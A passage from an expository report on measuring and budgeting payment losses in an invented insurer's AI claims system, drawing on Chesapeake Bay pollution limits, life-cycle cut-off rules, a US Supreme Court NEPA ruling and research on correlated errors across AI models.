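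The insurer can try a similar experiment on its claims agent. This suggestion rests on analogy, so the insurer would have to find out how well the experiment works on its own system. It needs a test copy of the system and past claims for which staff have established the correct payment.

1. Run the claims through the unchanged system several times and record the wrong payments.
2. Replace one component's output with correct output and leave everything else alone.
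3. Run the same claims again, and record which wrong payments disappear and how much money they involved.
4. Restore the component and repeat the test with the next one.

Staff can repair the document reader by typing out the bills, and the price-lookup server by substituting prices they have confirmed independently. The insurer cannot repair a hospital's billing agent, but it can ask the hospital for treatment records and work out what a sample of bills should have said. The commercial model is harder to repair because no perfect model exists to replace it. Experienced staff could make its decisions from the same inputs, whereas substituting another supplier's model would show only which of the two did better.

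Each test produces three numbers. The assessor counts the component's faults, finds the share of them that led to a wrong payment (the delivery factor), and calculates the average loss per wrong payment (the effect per delivered unit). A loss here means any difference from the correct payment, whether the insurer or a traveller bears it. These invented results are for 10,000 claims, or one month:

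| Source | Faults | Share reaching payment | Loss per wrong payment | Total loss | Share of all losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals' billing agents | 100 | 80% | €1,000 | €80,000 | 54% |
| Price-lookup server | 300 | 50% | €200 | €30,000 | 20% |
| Document reader | 400 | 10% | €500 | €20,000 | 14% |
| Commercial model | 100 | 60% | €300 | €18,000 | 12% |
| Total | 900 | | | €148,000 | 100% |

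The document reader has the most faults but ranks third by loss. A misread total often disagrees with the separate charges on the bill, so the agent or a member of staff usually notices. The billing agents' faults are more likely to go unnoticed because the charges on an inflated bill can still match its total. On average, a fault costs €800 in a hospital's bill and €50 in the document reader.

An assessor who tested only the commercial model would examine the source of 12% of the losses. Even a perfect model would leave €130,000 in losses. An assessor who tested all six declared connections would still miss the source of more than half the losses, because the insurer never declared the billing agents. The average loss is €1,000, so if the agent needs approval for any payment above €500, staff must be approving many of the inflated bills, and their checks belong in the assessment.

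These tests need large samples when faults are rare. In a sample of 1,000 claims, the insurer would expect only ten faults from the model, far too few to estimate what share reach payment. It could instead plant faults, much as Shenk added nitrogen. If staff put 200 misread figures into otherwise correct claims and 20 led to wrong payments, the true share would probably lie between 7% and 15%. The planted faults would have to resemble real ones, since crude errors are easier to catch.

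The total of €148,000 assumes that the losses are additive. Wang and colleagues found that the effects of different rivers were additive in their model, but the amounts were small, and two faults in a claims system may interact in ways that nitrogen from different rivers does not.

The results also help the assessor decide how far upstream to go. The translation service affects payments only through the document reader, so it cannot cause more than the reader's €20,000 of measured losses. If it caused a quarter of those losses, its share would be €5,000, about 3% of the total. Anything the translation service depends on could cause only part of that €5,000. The assessor can therefore rule out whole branches of the supply chain as large causes of ordinary payment errors without knowing everything in them.

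This reasoning fails if several components depend on the same supplier. If the document reader and the price-lookup server used the same outside model, that model could contribute to losses through both, and the upper limit would be €50,000.

### What cut-off rules leave out

People who do life cycle assessments have a similar problem when they try to add up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. A glass bottle needs sand and a furnace, the furnace needs steel, and the steelworks needs trucks and accountants. To keep the work manageable, assessors use cut-off rules to omit inputs they expect to matter little. For example, they might omit any material that makes up less than 1% of the product's mass.

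Suh, Lenzen and colleagues (2004) observe in *System boundary selection for life cycle inventories using hybrid approaches* that assessors typically don't choose system boundaries on a scientific basis. Doing so is difficult because an assessor who has never measured an input cannot be sure that it is small.

The result is a truncation error, the part of the total that lies beyond the cut-off. *Errors in Conventional and Input‐Output—based Life—Cycle Inventories* (Lenzen, 2000) found that this error varies between products but can be around 50%. *Uncertainty in IO-based LCI*, Lenzen's more detailed chapter for the Danish environment agency, estimates that an assessor who followed a product's suppliers and their suppliers, about 10,000 chains of inputs, would still capture only 50% to 80% of the total for most industries.

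His alternative is input-output analysis, which uses national statistics on what industries buy from one another. Let *A* be a table of the inputs that each industry needs per unit of output. Suppliers then contribute *A*, their suppliers contribute *A*², and so on. The whole chain adds up to

1 + *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = 1/(1 − *A*)

In the full method, *A* is a matrix and 1 is the identity matrix, but the idea is easier to see with a single number. Suppose that every euro of output requires 60 cents of inputs, and that every industry pollutes equally per euro. Total pollution across the supply chain is then 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 times the producer's own. An assessor who stopped after two layers of suppliers would count 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 = 1.96 times the producer's own pollution, or 78% of the total.

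Input-output analysis includes every layer, but only crudely. For example, it counts a hundred dollars' worth of electricity as the same amount of energy whether an aluminium smelter or a travel agency buys it, although they pay different prices. Lenzen estimates that the resulting errors in total energy use are about 10% to 20%. They are fairly small because many errors in the underlying data cancel out. Truncation errors, which come from leaving layers out, can't cancel because they always lower the total.

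Cut-offs can also distort comparisons. An assessment of electricity generation is reasonably complete after about 100 direct suppliers, while assessments of other industries are still less than 80% complete after 10,000 supply chains. A plastic bottle might therefore look cleaner than a glass one only because the same cut-off omitted more of its supply chain. An insurer comparing two claims systems could make this mistake if one supplier bundled its subcontractors into a single service and the other listed them separately.

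Yang and Heijungs (2019), in *Moving from completing system boundaries to more realistic modeling of the economy*, question whether an all-inclusive boundary is worth pursuing and whether the boundary is the main weakness of these assessments. They have a point, because if the insurer's estimate of €80,000 for the billing agents could be wrong by half, improving it would be more useful than finding another source worth €1,000.

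No national statistics show how errors pass between AI suppliers, so the insurer cannot copy Lenzen's method. But staff can estimate the total loss without identifying its causes, by taking a random sample of completed claims and establishing the correct payment for each. If the total came to €170,000 per 10,000 claims, the four sources in the table would leave €22,000 unexplained, and the missing sources would matter more than the commercial model.

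A cut-off should apply to the combined total of everything omitted, as well as to each source. Thirty sources that each caused 0.9% of the losses would all fall below a 1% cut-off, even though together they caused 27%.

### A railway and the oil it would carry

The best-known recent argument for a narrow scope comes from the US Supreme Court. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before making them. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the decision was whether to allow an 88-mile railway in Utah that would carry crude oil from the Uinta Basin to the national rail network. From there, trains could take it to Gulf Coast refineries.

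The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railways, produced an environmental study of more than 3,600 pages, including supporting documents, and approved the railway. It acknowledged that the railway would increase oil production but did not examine the effects of drilling and refining in detail. A federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that it should have.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision on 29 May 2025. The eight justices who took part agreed on the result but split five to three on the reasons. Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, explain that Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion told courts to defer to agencies on how far a review should extend. The majority also held that an agency need not study projects separate in time or place from the one under review, or projects outside its authority that other parties would start.

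The Board did not have to study further drilling merely because it could foresee it. According to Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025), the majority reasoned that a foreseeable effect may still be irrelevant to the agency's decision, or that it may be unreasonable to hold the agency responsible for it. Distance alone does not exclude an effect, however. If pollution from the railway itself ran into a river and harmed fish many miles away, that harm could still fall within the study.

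Justice Sotomayor, writing for the other three justices, reached the same result with a shorter argument. Railways have a legal duty to carry whatever goods customers bring them, and the Board had no power to reject a line because of the harm those goods might do, so it did not need to study that harm. This reasoning depends on the Board's particular powers and is less useful to an agency with broader ones.

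The majority also blamed wide reviews for delaying or preventing railways, housing and wind turbines. Before Congress set limits in 2023, the average study was more than 600 pages long and took four to five years. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), an article by two lawyers at the Pacific Legal Foundation, approves of the ruling and criticises lower courts for enforcing the law too zealously.

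Critics dispute both the costs and the reasoning. *Repealing Environmental Law’s Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law*, in the *Texas Law Review*, points out that the majority cited no evidence for its claims about lost infrastructure and jobs. It adds that agencies often change their plans after a study reveals harm, even when no law requires it. Research cited by Columbia Law School found that only one in 450 NEPA decisions ended in litigation between 2001 and 2013.

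Kranz and Perls object to the assumption that upstream and downstream effects are "someone else's problem". The justices expected other agencies to review the drilling and refining, but most US environmental laws deal with one source or one pollutant at a time, so the combined effect may go unreviewed. Within days of the ruling, the Department of the Interior relied on it to approve the expansion of a coal mine in Montana. The department said it did not have to analyse the effects of burning the coal because it had no control over them.

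The ruling decides what a court can force an agency to study, which differs from what someone needs to know to judge a risk. A legal duty has to be fairly predictable, because opponents can use any omission to delay a project for years. But an assessor who looks one step too far usually loses only some time and money. Even under the ruling, agencies may study more than the minimum.

The insurer also differs from the Board because it decides whether to pay a hospital's bill and can therefore prevent the loss. The Court's reasoning about authority would not excuse the insurer from examining inflated bills.

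The majority's view does give assessors a good test, which is whether the information could affect a decision. If the insurer would do the same thing whatever it learned about a supplier's supplier, it has little reason to pay for an investigation. The insurer should apply this test broadly, because a risk that nobody can reduce might still be a reason to lower payment limits, buy insurance or cancel the launch.

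### A stopping rule

An assessor could combine these ideas by asking three questions about each further link, upstream or downstream:

- Size: could it plausibly cause more than 5% of the losses? For the invented insurer, that is €7,400 per 10,000 claims.
- Foreseeability: is there evidence that it happens or soon will, such as an entry in the logs, an incident at a similar company or an announced change?
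- Power to act: could the insurer, or somebody it can influence, reduce the harm or protect people from it?

The 5% is a choice, like the 75% that defines the Chesapeake airshed, so an assessor should state it before seeing the results. The assessor then uses the answers to decide how to treat the link.

| Answers | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Large, foreseeable, and somebody can act | Examine in detail, then ask the same questions about the next link |
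| Large and foreseeable, but nobody can act | Measure or estimate it at the edge and keep it in the total |
| Small but foreseeable | Record an estimate and stop, provided that everything omitted this way stays below 10% of the losses |
| No evidence that it happens | Stop, and write down what evidence would change the decision |
| Rare but severe | Examine it whatever its average size, if the assessor can describe a realistic way for it to happen |

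The assessor counts the harm from a source whether or not they can do anything about it, and considers their power to act only when deciding how closely to examine that source. This avoids repeating the Chesapeake officials' mistake with "controllable" loads.

Under this rule, the insurer would examine the hospitals' billing agents in detail. It would also go one step beyond the price-lookup server, to the web pages that supply some of its prices, because those pages could account for much of the server's €30,000. It could stop before finding out who owns each page, because if the pages proved unreliable, it would ask for a different source of prices regardless of the owner.

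When assessing whether payments are correct, the insurer could record the translation service's €5,000 and examine the service no further. Privacy needs a separate decision because the service receives the text of medical bills and could leak it even if every translation were perfect. The commercial model's training data might be responsible for much of the model's €18,000, but the insurer would still treat the data as a boundary condition because it can neither inspect nor change them.

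Downstream, the assessor follows the effects of a payment decision until the harm to the protected outcome is complete. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses a €2,000 hospital bill. The traveller might pay it and recover the money a month later, or might be unable to pay and miss an operation. The insurer can phone a sample of travellers whose valid claims it refused to find out how often each happens. If some of them went without treatment, it should follow that branch further because the harm could be severe. It could stop before estimating the effect on hospitals' finances, unless it is such a large customer that its refusals might force a clinic to close.

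The exception for rare and severe harm is necessary because the average cost can be low even when the worst outcome would be disastrous. Suppose a leak of the insurer's whole archive of medical records has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost €50 million in compensation and other losses. The average cost is €50,000 a year, or about €4,200 a month, which is below the €7,400 threshold. But the insurer might not survive paying €50 million, and compensation would not make the records private again.

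The assessor can act on such a risk without knowing its precise probability, which is often harder to estimate than the damage is to limit, for example by ensuring that no single password opens the whole archive. Requiring a realistic route keeps the exception from covering every imaginable risk. An assessor can investigate the claim that "the email service's access key could open every stored message", but not the claim that "an AI system might do something catastrophic".

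### Where the rule fails

To apply the rule, the assessor has to estimate a source's share of the losses before anyone has examined the source. Upper limits from the repair tests help only with sources that act through a component the insurer has tested. To check the estimates, the assessor could examine a few excluded sources chosen at random. If one turned out to cause 8% of the losses, the assessor would have reason to trust the other estimates much less.

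Delivery factors can also change abruptly. The document reader's 10% is low because later checks catch most of its mistakes, just as a reservoir traps much of the nitrogen that would otherwise reach the Bay. If the insurer dropped those checks to save money, more mistakes would reach payment even though the reader made no more of them than before. Fraudsters could also raise the share that reaches payment by learning which misreadings get through. If that share rose from 10% to 50%, the reader would cause €100,000 of losses and become the largest source in the table.

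Another weakness of measuring harm in euros is that a €300 underpayment counts the same as a €300 overpayment. The underpayment may hurt a traveller on a low income far more than the overpayment hurts the insurer. An assessor could set a lower threshold for harm to travellers or rank their losses separately. Either would be a judgement about fairness that can't be settled by isolation runs, and travellers should have some say in it.

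The rule works worst for harm that many companies cause together. Suppose 30 insurers use similar claims agents, and each causes about 3% of the pressure on hospitals to inflate their bills. Every insurer could apply the 5% threshold correctly and leave this effect out, so nobody would examine it. Only somebody with data from all 30, such as a regulator, would find that the combined effect was well above the threshold.

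## Adding up the influences and setting limits for each

The repair tests estimate how much each source costs the invented insurer, but not how much loss it should accept from each. US water managers deal with a similar problem by setting a total maximum daily load, the most of a pollutant that a body of water can receive and still meet its quality standards.

### The load equation

EPA's *Overview of Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)* gives the limit as a sum:

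TMDL = ΣWLA + ΣLA + MOS

Σ means "the sum of". WLA is a wasteload allocation, the amount that one point source, such as a sewage works, may release. LA is a load allocation, the equivalent for a diffuse source such as farmland or for natural background pollution. MOS is the margin of safety, which allows for uncertainty in the estimates.

For this purpose, a point source is one that needs a federal discharge permit, so regulators can write its allocation into the permit. For diffuse sources, they rely on a mix of state and local rules, subsidies and voluntary schemes. Managers estimate the total pollution the water can take before dividing that amount among the sources, so the shares have to fit within the total.

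The Chesapeake plan is the largest of more than 40,000 in the United States, according to EPA's *Frequent Questions about the Chesapeake Bay TMDL*. It sets 276 limits, one each for nitrogen, phosphorus and sediment in 92 parts of the Bay. To find the overall limit, EPA ran its computer model with less and less pollution until the water had enough oxygen. EPA's *Section 6. Establishing the Allocations for the Basin-Jurisdictions* (2014) reports that this happened at about 190 million pounds of nitrogen a year, except in part of one river. EPA reached that conclusion partly by setting aside the model's results in seven places where it trusted other evidence more. After the states had submitted their plans, the final nitrogen limit was 185.9 million pounds (84 million kg) a year, 25% below the 2009 level.

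Dividing up the total was harder than estimating it with the model, because it also required judging what was fair. EPA's main rule was that the river basins whose pollution does the most harm per pound must make the deepest cuts. New York and West Virginia rejected the resulting method, New York partly because it favoured faster-growing states. EPA eventually allowed New York an extra million pounds of nitrogen, partly because states on the Bay benefit more from clean water than states far upstream. It first used the model to check that the Bay could take the extra nitrogen.

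EPA's *Chesapeake Bay Total Maximum Daily Load for Nitrogen, Phosphorus and Sediment* (2010) sets a separate limit of 15.7 million pounds (7.1 million kg) on nitrogen that falls from the air directly onto tidal water, down from an earlier load of 17.9 million pounds. Including this, the overall nitrogen limit is 201.6 million pounds. Nitrogen that falls on land mixes with fertiliser and manure, so EPA counted it in the states' shares. If EPA had ignored the expected improvement in air quality, farms and sewage works would have had to cut more. Linker and colleagues add that if national rules clean the air more than expected, the states can relax their own controls correspondingly.

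### Two kinds of margin

Managers can set a margin of safety explicitly, by leaving a stated part of the limit unallocated, or implicitly, by making cautious assumptions. EPA chose an implicit margin for nitrogen and phosphorus.

For example, EPA based the nitrogen limit on the parts of the Bay that are hardest to protect. The plan therefore requires cuts more than 50 million pounds deeper than many other parts need to meet their oxygen standards. EPA also gave no credit for cleaning up other coastal rivers, which should lower the nitrogen in the seawater entering the Bay. But an implicit margin has no stated size, so it is hard to tell whether it is large enough or whether later decisions have used it up.

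EPA used an explicit margin for sediment because the model had overestimated water clarity. The model predicted that most of the Bay would have clear enough water at the 2009 load of about 8 billion pounds a year, but surveys of underwater grasses and water clarity showed that most of it did not. EPA set the limit at 6.45 billion pounds a year and described the 19% difference as the margin of safety.

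That 19% margin provides only limited reassurance. EPA chose the limit by estimating how much sediment the phosphorus controls would remove anyway, not by calculating the model's likely error. EPA also measured the margin from 8 billion pounds, a load the surveys had already shown to be too high. Part of the 19% therefore corrects a known error, and only the rest can cover unknown ones.

### The insurer's budget

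Suppose the invented insurer decides that wrong payments may cost at most €100,000 a month, or €10 per claim on average. It might base this figure on what its staff used to lose when they settled claims by hand. It keeps 10% as an explicit margin, which leaves €90,000 for the four sources in its loss table. These now cause €148,000, so the insurer has to remove €58,000. This allocation would fit:

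| Source | Type | Present loss | Allocation | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals' billing agents | Diffuse | €80,000 | €40,000 | 50% |
| Price-lookup server | Point | €30,000 | €18,000 | 40% |
| Document reader | Point | €20,000 | €15,000 | 25% |
| Commercial model | Point | €18,000 | €17,000 | 6% |
| Margin of safety | | | €10,000 | |
| Total | | €148,000 | €100,000 | |

A perfect model would still leave €130,000 of losses, so the insurer cannot meet its limit by improving the model alone. If it did not reduce the billing agents' €80,000, it would have to keep losses from the other three sources to €10,000 or less in total.

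The €40,000 limit for billing agents applies to the losses that remain after the insurer's own checks, and is not an instruction to hospitals. Now, 80% of the faults in hospitals' bills lead to a wrong payment. Better checks that reduced that share to 40% would halve the loss, even if the hospitals changed nothing.

Stricter checks may also shift losses from the insurer to its customers, which the total would not show. The insurer should therefore have separate limits for overpayments and underpayments, just as the Bay has separate limits for nitrogen and phosphorus.

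The insurer should compare its 10% margin with the errors in its estimates. That margin, €10,000, would not cover the €22,000 in losses that had no known source in the earlier sampling example. The insurer could set a separate allowance for unexplained losses, as water managers do for natural background pollution. If it could not reduce those losses, the four known sources would have to share €68,000 instead of €90,000.

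It also needs a rule for new components. EPA's *Section 10. Implementation and Adaptive Management* (2014) requires a state to offset any added pollution that has no allocation with a measurable reduction. Under a similar rule, if the insurer added a service for reading handwritten bills and tests suggested it would cause €3,000 of losses a month, the insurer would have to cut losses elsewhere by at least €3,000 a month.

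### Why faults may not add up

The budget adds up losses as if they were kilograms of nitrogen, but some losses may occur only when two components fail on the same claim. Suppose a hospital's agent charges €300 for a €200 X-ray, and the price-lookup server wrongly gives the usual price as €280. The claims agent accepts the bill because it is less than 20% above that price. It would have queried the bill if the server had given the correct price, and the server's error would have been harmless if the hospital's agent had charged €200.

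Suppose that €15,000 of the monthly losses need both faults in this way. Repairing either source prevents them, so the same €15,000 appears in the results of both repair tests. The losses actually divide like this:

| Cause | Loss |
|---|---|
| Billing fault alone | €65,000 |
| Price fault alone | €15,000 |
| Billing fault and price fault together | €15,000 |
| Document reader | €20,000 |
| Commercial model | €18,000 |
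| True total | €133,000 |

The savings from the separate tests still add up to €148,000. Repairing both the bills and the prices saves €95,000, less than the €110,000 expected from the separate tests. The saving from each repair also depends on the order. Once the prices are right, correcting the bills saves another €65,000, though a manager might have expected €80,000.

Separate tests can also miss losses altogether. Suppose a policy excludes off-piste skiing, but the document reader drops the line of the bill that mentions it, and the model would have misread the exclusion anyway. The insurer wrongly pays the claim unless both faults are repaired. If claims like this cost €10,000 a month, testing each repair separately would detect none of that loss. This is the more dangerous error for a budget, because every source could appear to be within its allocation while the total exceeded the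 limit.

A test of a pair shows both effects. The insurer repairs two components together and calculates:

interaction = saving from both − saving from the first alone − saving from the second alone

For the bills and prices, this is €95,000 − €80,000 − €30,000, or −€15,000. For the document reader and the model, it is +€10,000. The insurer can often find an overlap like the first without a new test, because both separate repairs corrected some of the same claims. An effect like the second appears only when staff repair both components at once.

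The number of tests grows quickly with the number of components. Four components make 6 pairs, nine make 36 and twenty make 190. Testing combinations of every size would take 16 tests for four components, 512 for nine and more than a million for twenty. Staff need to prepare the correct bills, prices and decisions only once, but each combination needs several runs because the model's answers vary.

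A method that needs fewer runs is to repair each component alone, then repair everything except that component. If a component does not interact with the others, the saving in the first test should equal the loss that remains in the second. Repairing the bills alone saves €80,000, but repairing everything else leaves only €65,000 of losses, so €15,000 of the saving overlaps with other repairs. Including one run with nothing repaired and one with everything repaired, nine components need 20 combinations instead of 512. The insurer can then test pairs only where the two amounts differ. Opposite interactions could cancel out, so this method helps the insurer choose what to test next but does not prove that nothing interacts.

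The Bay's managers also had to allow for interactions, because algae need both nitrogen and phosphorus. EPA let states trade one pollutant for the other at deliberately unfavourable rates. A state that removed a pound of phosphorus could add 5 pounds of nitrogen, but it had to remove 15 pounds of nitrogen to add a pound of phosphorus. One calculation put the true rate at about 9 pounds of nitrogen to 1 of phosphorus, though it varied considerably. EPA also reran its model to confirm that the Bay would still meet its standards with these trades. The insurer should likewise make all its planned changes together in a test copy and measure the combined loss before it approves the budget.

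### Harms that do not belong in a budget

A budget makes sense when some amount of harm is tolerable and a reduction in one place can make up for an increase in another. Neither is true of a leak of the insurer's whole archive of medical records. Its average cost, about €4,200 a month in the earlier example, would fit inside the €10,000 margin, but setting that money aside would not protect the records. Nor would a leak be more acceptable in a month when the document reader caused less harm.

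The same problem arises if a traveller misses an urgent operation because the agent wrongly refused a €2,000 bill, since the budget would record only €2,000. For harms like these, the insurer needs firm rules, for example that no single password can open the archive and that a doctor reviews any refusal that could delay urgent treatment. Some of the Bay's standards work this way. The oxygen standard for the deepest channels is a minimum that applies at every moment, because animals could suffocate during a bad week even if the monthly average was good.

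A budget is also unsuitable for unfair treatment of a group, because a satisfactory total can hide it. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about 4 million job applications that the company pymetrics had screened for 156 employers. Its software recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% from white applicants. The rate for Black applicants was 90% of the rate for white applicants, above the 80% warning level in US guidelines. But when the researchers examined each position separately, 10.6% of those with enough data had a ratio below 80% and a statistically significant disparity against Black applicants.

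### When many companies fail the same people

Even if every company stays within its own limit, their mistakes may fall on the same people. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three employers and ten excellent candidates. Each employer wrongly rejects two of the ten. If all three reject the same two, those two have no job. If they all reject different people, six candidates are rejected once each and nobody is rejected by all three. An auditor who examined only one employer would find a 20% error rate in either case.

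Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, had proposed a measure of this overlap:

*H* = share of people whom every system fails ÷ product of the systems' failure rates

If the systems fail independently, the expected value of *H* is 1. In the hiring example, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of candidates would then be rejected by all three employers. If all three reject the same two candidates, the actual share is 20% and *H* is 25.

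The researchers used this measure to test whether shared components cause shared failures. Simple models trained on the same credit or census records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate records, although their average error rates were nearly identical. Sharing a large pre-trained model had mixed effects. In tests on photographs of faces, failures overlapped more among models trained from scratch than among those built on a shared model, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

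Toups and colleagues then examined nine commercial systems for recognising speech, facial expressions and the sentiment of text, using results from 2020 to 2022. On all eleven datasets, the three competing systems failed together more often than chance would predict. In one speech test, their error rates were 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their failures had been independent, all three would have failed on about 2.7% of recordings, but all three actually failed on 12.9%. Cases that every system got wrong made up 27% of the cases on which a system could have improved, but only 10% of those on which it did.

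Recent language models also share errors, even when different companies make them. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. An insurer that checks one company's model with another's may therefore catch fewer mistakes than it expects.

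Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had picked applicants independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% received none, though some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked ten models to choose between pairs of invented job candidates. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine models usually preferred the rival. The original models excluded 5.6% of candidates, which rose to 17.3% after the models were further trained to be assistants. Most of the rise came from greater agreement about qualifications, which employers may welcome. But 20.1% of older candidates were excluded, compared with 14.5% of younger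 ones with the same skills and job histories. The models were fairly small and the candidates invented, so these rates may not apply to real hiring.

The pymetrics records give the best evidence from real use, although they end in 2022 and concern software that scored applicants on online games. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten, more than chance would produce. The researchers also calculated how each applicant would have fared with every pymetrics model, and found that every applicant would have been recommended by at least one. But applicants would have needed to apply for 25 positions to bring the share with no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

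### Disagreement about shared failures

Some researchers think studies like these exaggerate the problem. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, point out that two independent models will often fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. When they allowed for difficulty, the apparent overlap between models shrank greatly and sometimes reversed. But they also found that this correction can hide the overlap researchers want to measure, because if all the models in a study share a blind spot, the questions that expose it will look hard.

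Toups and colleagues had deliberately made no such correction, because what is hard for one kind of system may be easy for another, or for a person. The reason makes little difference to somebody whom every system fails, but it does affect the choice of remedy. A more varied set of models would help with a shared blind spot but might not help with a bill that is illegible to everyone.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that using a single algorithm raises the risk of excluding people everywhere, and conclude that the case against it is weaker than critics suppose. Kim and colleagues found in simulations that when every employer used the same model, applicants who got jobs were more likely to get one they wanted, because several employers had made them offers. This benefit does not help applicants who received no offers, and it has no obvious equivalent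 in insurance claims, where a hospital cannot choose which insurer will pay a bill.

In the hypothetical insurer's market, a shared failure would most likely hurt a small clinic. If 30 insurers use the same model and it misreads the clinic's honest but unusual bills, each insurer would refuse only a few bills and stay within its limit, but the clinic might not get paid by any of them.

A shared model also makes bad months coincide. Suppose the monthly loss of each of the 30 insurers has a standard deviation, a measure of its typical variation, of €20,000. If the losses vary independently, the standard deviation of the total is about €110,000 (€20,000 × √30), because good and bad months partly cancel out. If they all rise and fall together, it is €600,000. The insurers' combined margin of €300,000 (30 × €10,000) would cover nearly every bad month if the losses were independent, but far fewer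 if they moved together.

A single insurer cannot measure this overlap because it sees only its own refusals. It can ask its supplier how many other insurers use the same model and settings, and it can let clinics appeal to a person who hasn't seen the model's answer. Bone and colleagues suggest that regulators run standard audits to compare different companies' decisions. An insurance regulator could collect refusals from all 30 insurers, look for clinics that no insurer pays, and have staff read a sample of those clinics' bills to see whether the refusals were justified.

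## Getting outside evidence, stating the limits and reopening the scope

The invented insurer needs to reduce its losses by €58,000 a month, and €17,000 of that depends on the two companies that supply the price-lookup server and the document reader. Both might promise to improve, but the insurer could not force them to. The 2010 plan for the Chesapeake Bay also depended on promises by others, and enough time has passed to see how many were kept.

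### Reasonable assurance and backstops

Unlike sewage works, most farms don't have permits, but the two groups' allocations are connected because the Bay's total limit is fixed. The more EPA expects farms to cut, the more the sewage works may release. If the farms then fall short, the water will fail its standards even if every sewage works obeys its permit.

EPA's *Chesapeake Bay TMDL* (2010) therefore called for "reasonable assurance" that the cuts from diffuse sources would happen. For a point source, the permit provides this assurance. For diffuse sources, EPA could consider whether suitable methods of reducing the pollution exist, whether they are technically feasible at the required scale, and whether people are very likely to adopt them. If nobody could demonstrate reasonable assurance, EPA would have to require the point sources to make the missing cuts.

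The six states and the District of Columbia sent EPA draft plans in September 2010. Only one plan met its targets for all three pollutants, and none gave EPA full assurance. EPA proposed backstops, which were tighter limits on the sources whose permits it could control. The final plans arrived between late November and late December. EPA judged that six of the seven met their overall targets or came very close and that five gave adequate assurance, so it reduced or removed most of the backstops.

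That left New York, Pennsylvania and West Virginia. New York's plan exceeded its nitrogen target by 5%, and EPA closed the gap partly by tightening the limits on the state's sewage works. EPA was not convinced that Pennsylvania's plan for urban stormwater or West Virginia's plan for farms would achieve the cuts, so it moved part of each state's allocation from the diffuse category to the permitted one, as a warning that it might regulate those sources later.

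EPA says the plans improved because it worked closely with the states. The threat probably helped too, since if a state's plan for its farms had been vague, its own cities would have had to pay for the missing cuts.

### What the region had achieved by 2025

The Chesapeake Bay Program, the partnership that coordinates the clean-up, has published estimates of the results at the 2025 deadline. Its current model gives higher loads for 2009 than EPA's did in 2010, so the program's goals are not directly comparable with the limits in the original plan.

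| Pollutant | 2009 load (pounds a year) | 2025 load | Goal | Share of goal met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen | 297.1 million | 252.7 million | 219.5 million | 57% |
| Phosphorus | 16.8 million | 13.2 million | 12.8 million | 90% |
| Sediment | 18.8 billion | 17.6 billion | 18.6 billion | 100% |

The sediment result is less impressive than it looks, because the goal required a cut of only about 1%. Nitrogen was the hardest to cut. Upgrades to wastewater plants produced 64% of the nitrogen cuts since 2009, or about 28 million pounds a year, and cuts from all other sources totaled about 16 million. The region still has to remove another 33 million.

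Legal permits must have helped, because a city with a permit had to upgrade its plant or break the law. But a sewage works also has a single owner, a pipe where anyone can measure the pollution, and a well-understood engineering solution. Public money was also available for the upgrades. Nobody tested what similar plants would do with the same money but no permits, so the results cannot show how much of the 64% was due to the law.

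Some of the evidence points the other way. The largest cuts between 2020 and 2025 came from farms and stormwater, although most farms have no discharge permit. Pennsylvania's governor reported that the state had cut ten times as much nitrogen in five years as in the previous decade, and credited work with farmers, local leaders and non-profit organisations. West Virginia, whose plan for farms EPA had doubted in 2010, met all its goals. Voluntary measures can evidently work if somebody pays for them, but they took longer. Estimates of their effect are also less certain, because the model credits a farmer with an estimated reduction for each method adopted, whereas a works can measure the nitrogen leaving its pipe.

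Permits also need someone to enforce them. Under a 2023 settlement, EPA agreed to check permitted sources every six months until the end of 2025, according to its *Key Developments in the Chesapeake Bay Watershed*.

The insurer can apply EPA's test to its own suppliers. The price-lookup server's allocation requires a €12,000 cut in monthly losses. Suppose the supplier offers to replace web pages with hospitals' official price lists. It has lists for Spain and France but none for Thailand, and gives no date for getting more. The insurer might reasonably count €4,000 of the promised saving and, as a backstop for the other €8,000, have staff check every claim whose price still comes from a web page. The extra work gives the insurer a reason to keep pressing the supplier, and it can stop the checks once the prices prove reliable.

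### Influence and notice

IFC's handbook on cumulative impacts distinguishes a company's own impact from its leverage, its ability to influence others. A company should reduce its own contribution to a shared problem and make its best efforts to get governments and other companies to deal with the rest. For instance, a mine that takes a tenth of a river's water can reduce its own use, but protecting the river also requires action by farmers and the water authority, which the mine can only try to influence.

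The insurer's impact includes every claim that its agent pays wrongly, whoever wrote the bill. The insurer has some leverage over hospitals because they want to be paid quickly. It could offer to settle bills within five days if the hospital attaches treatment records, which would make inflated charges easier to spot. But it should count the saving only after the bills have changed, because hospitals might ignore the offer.

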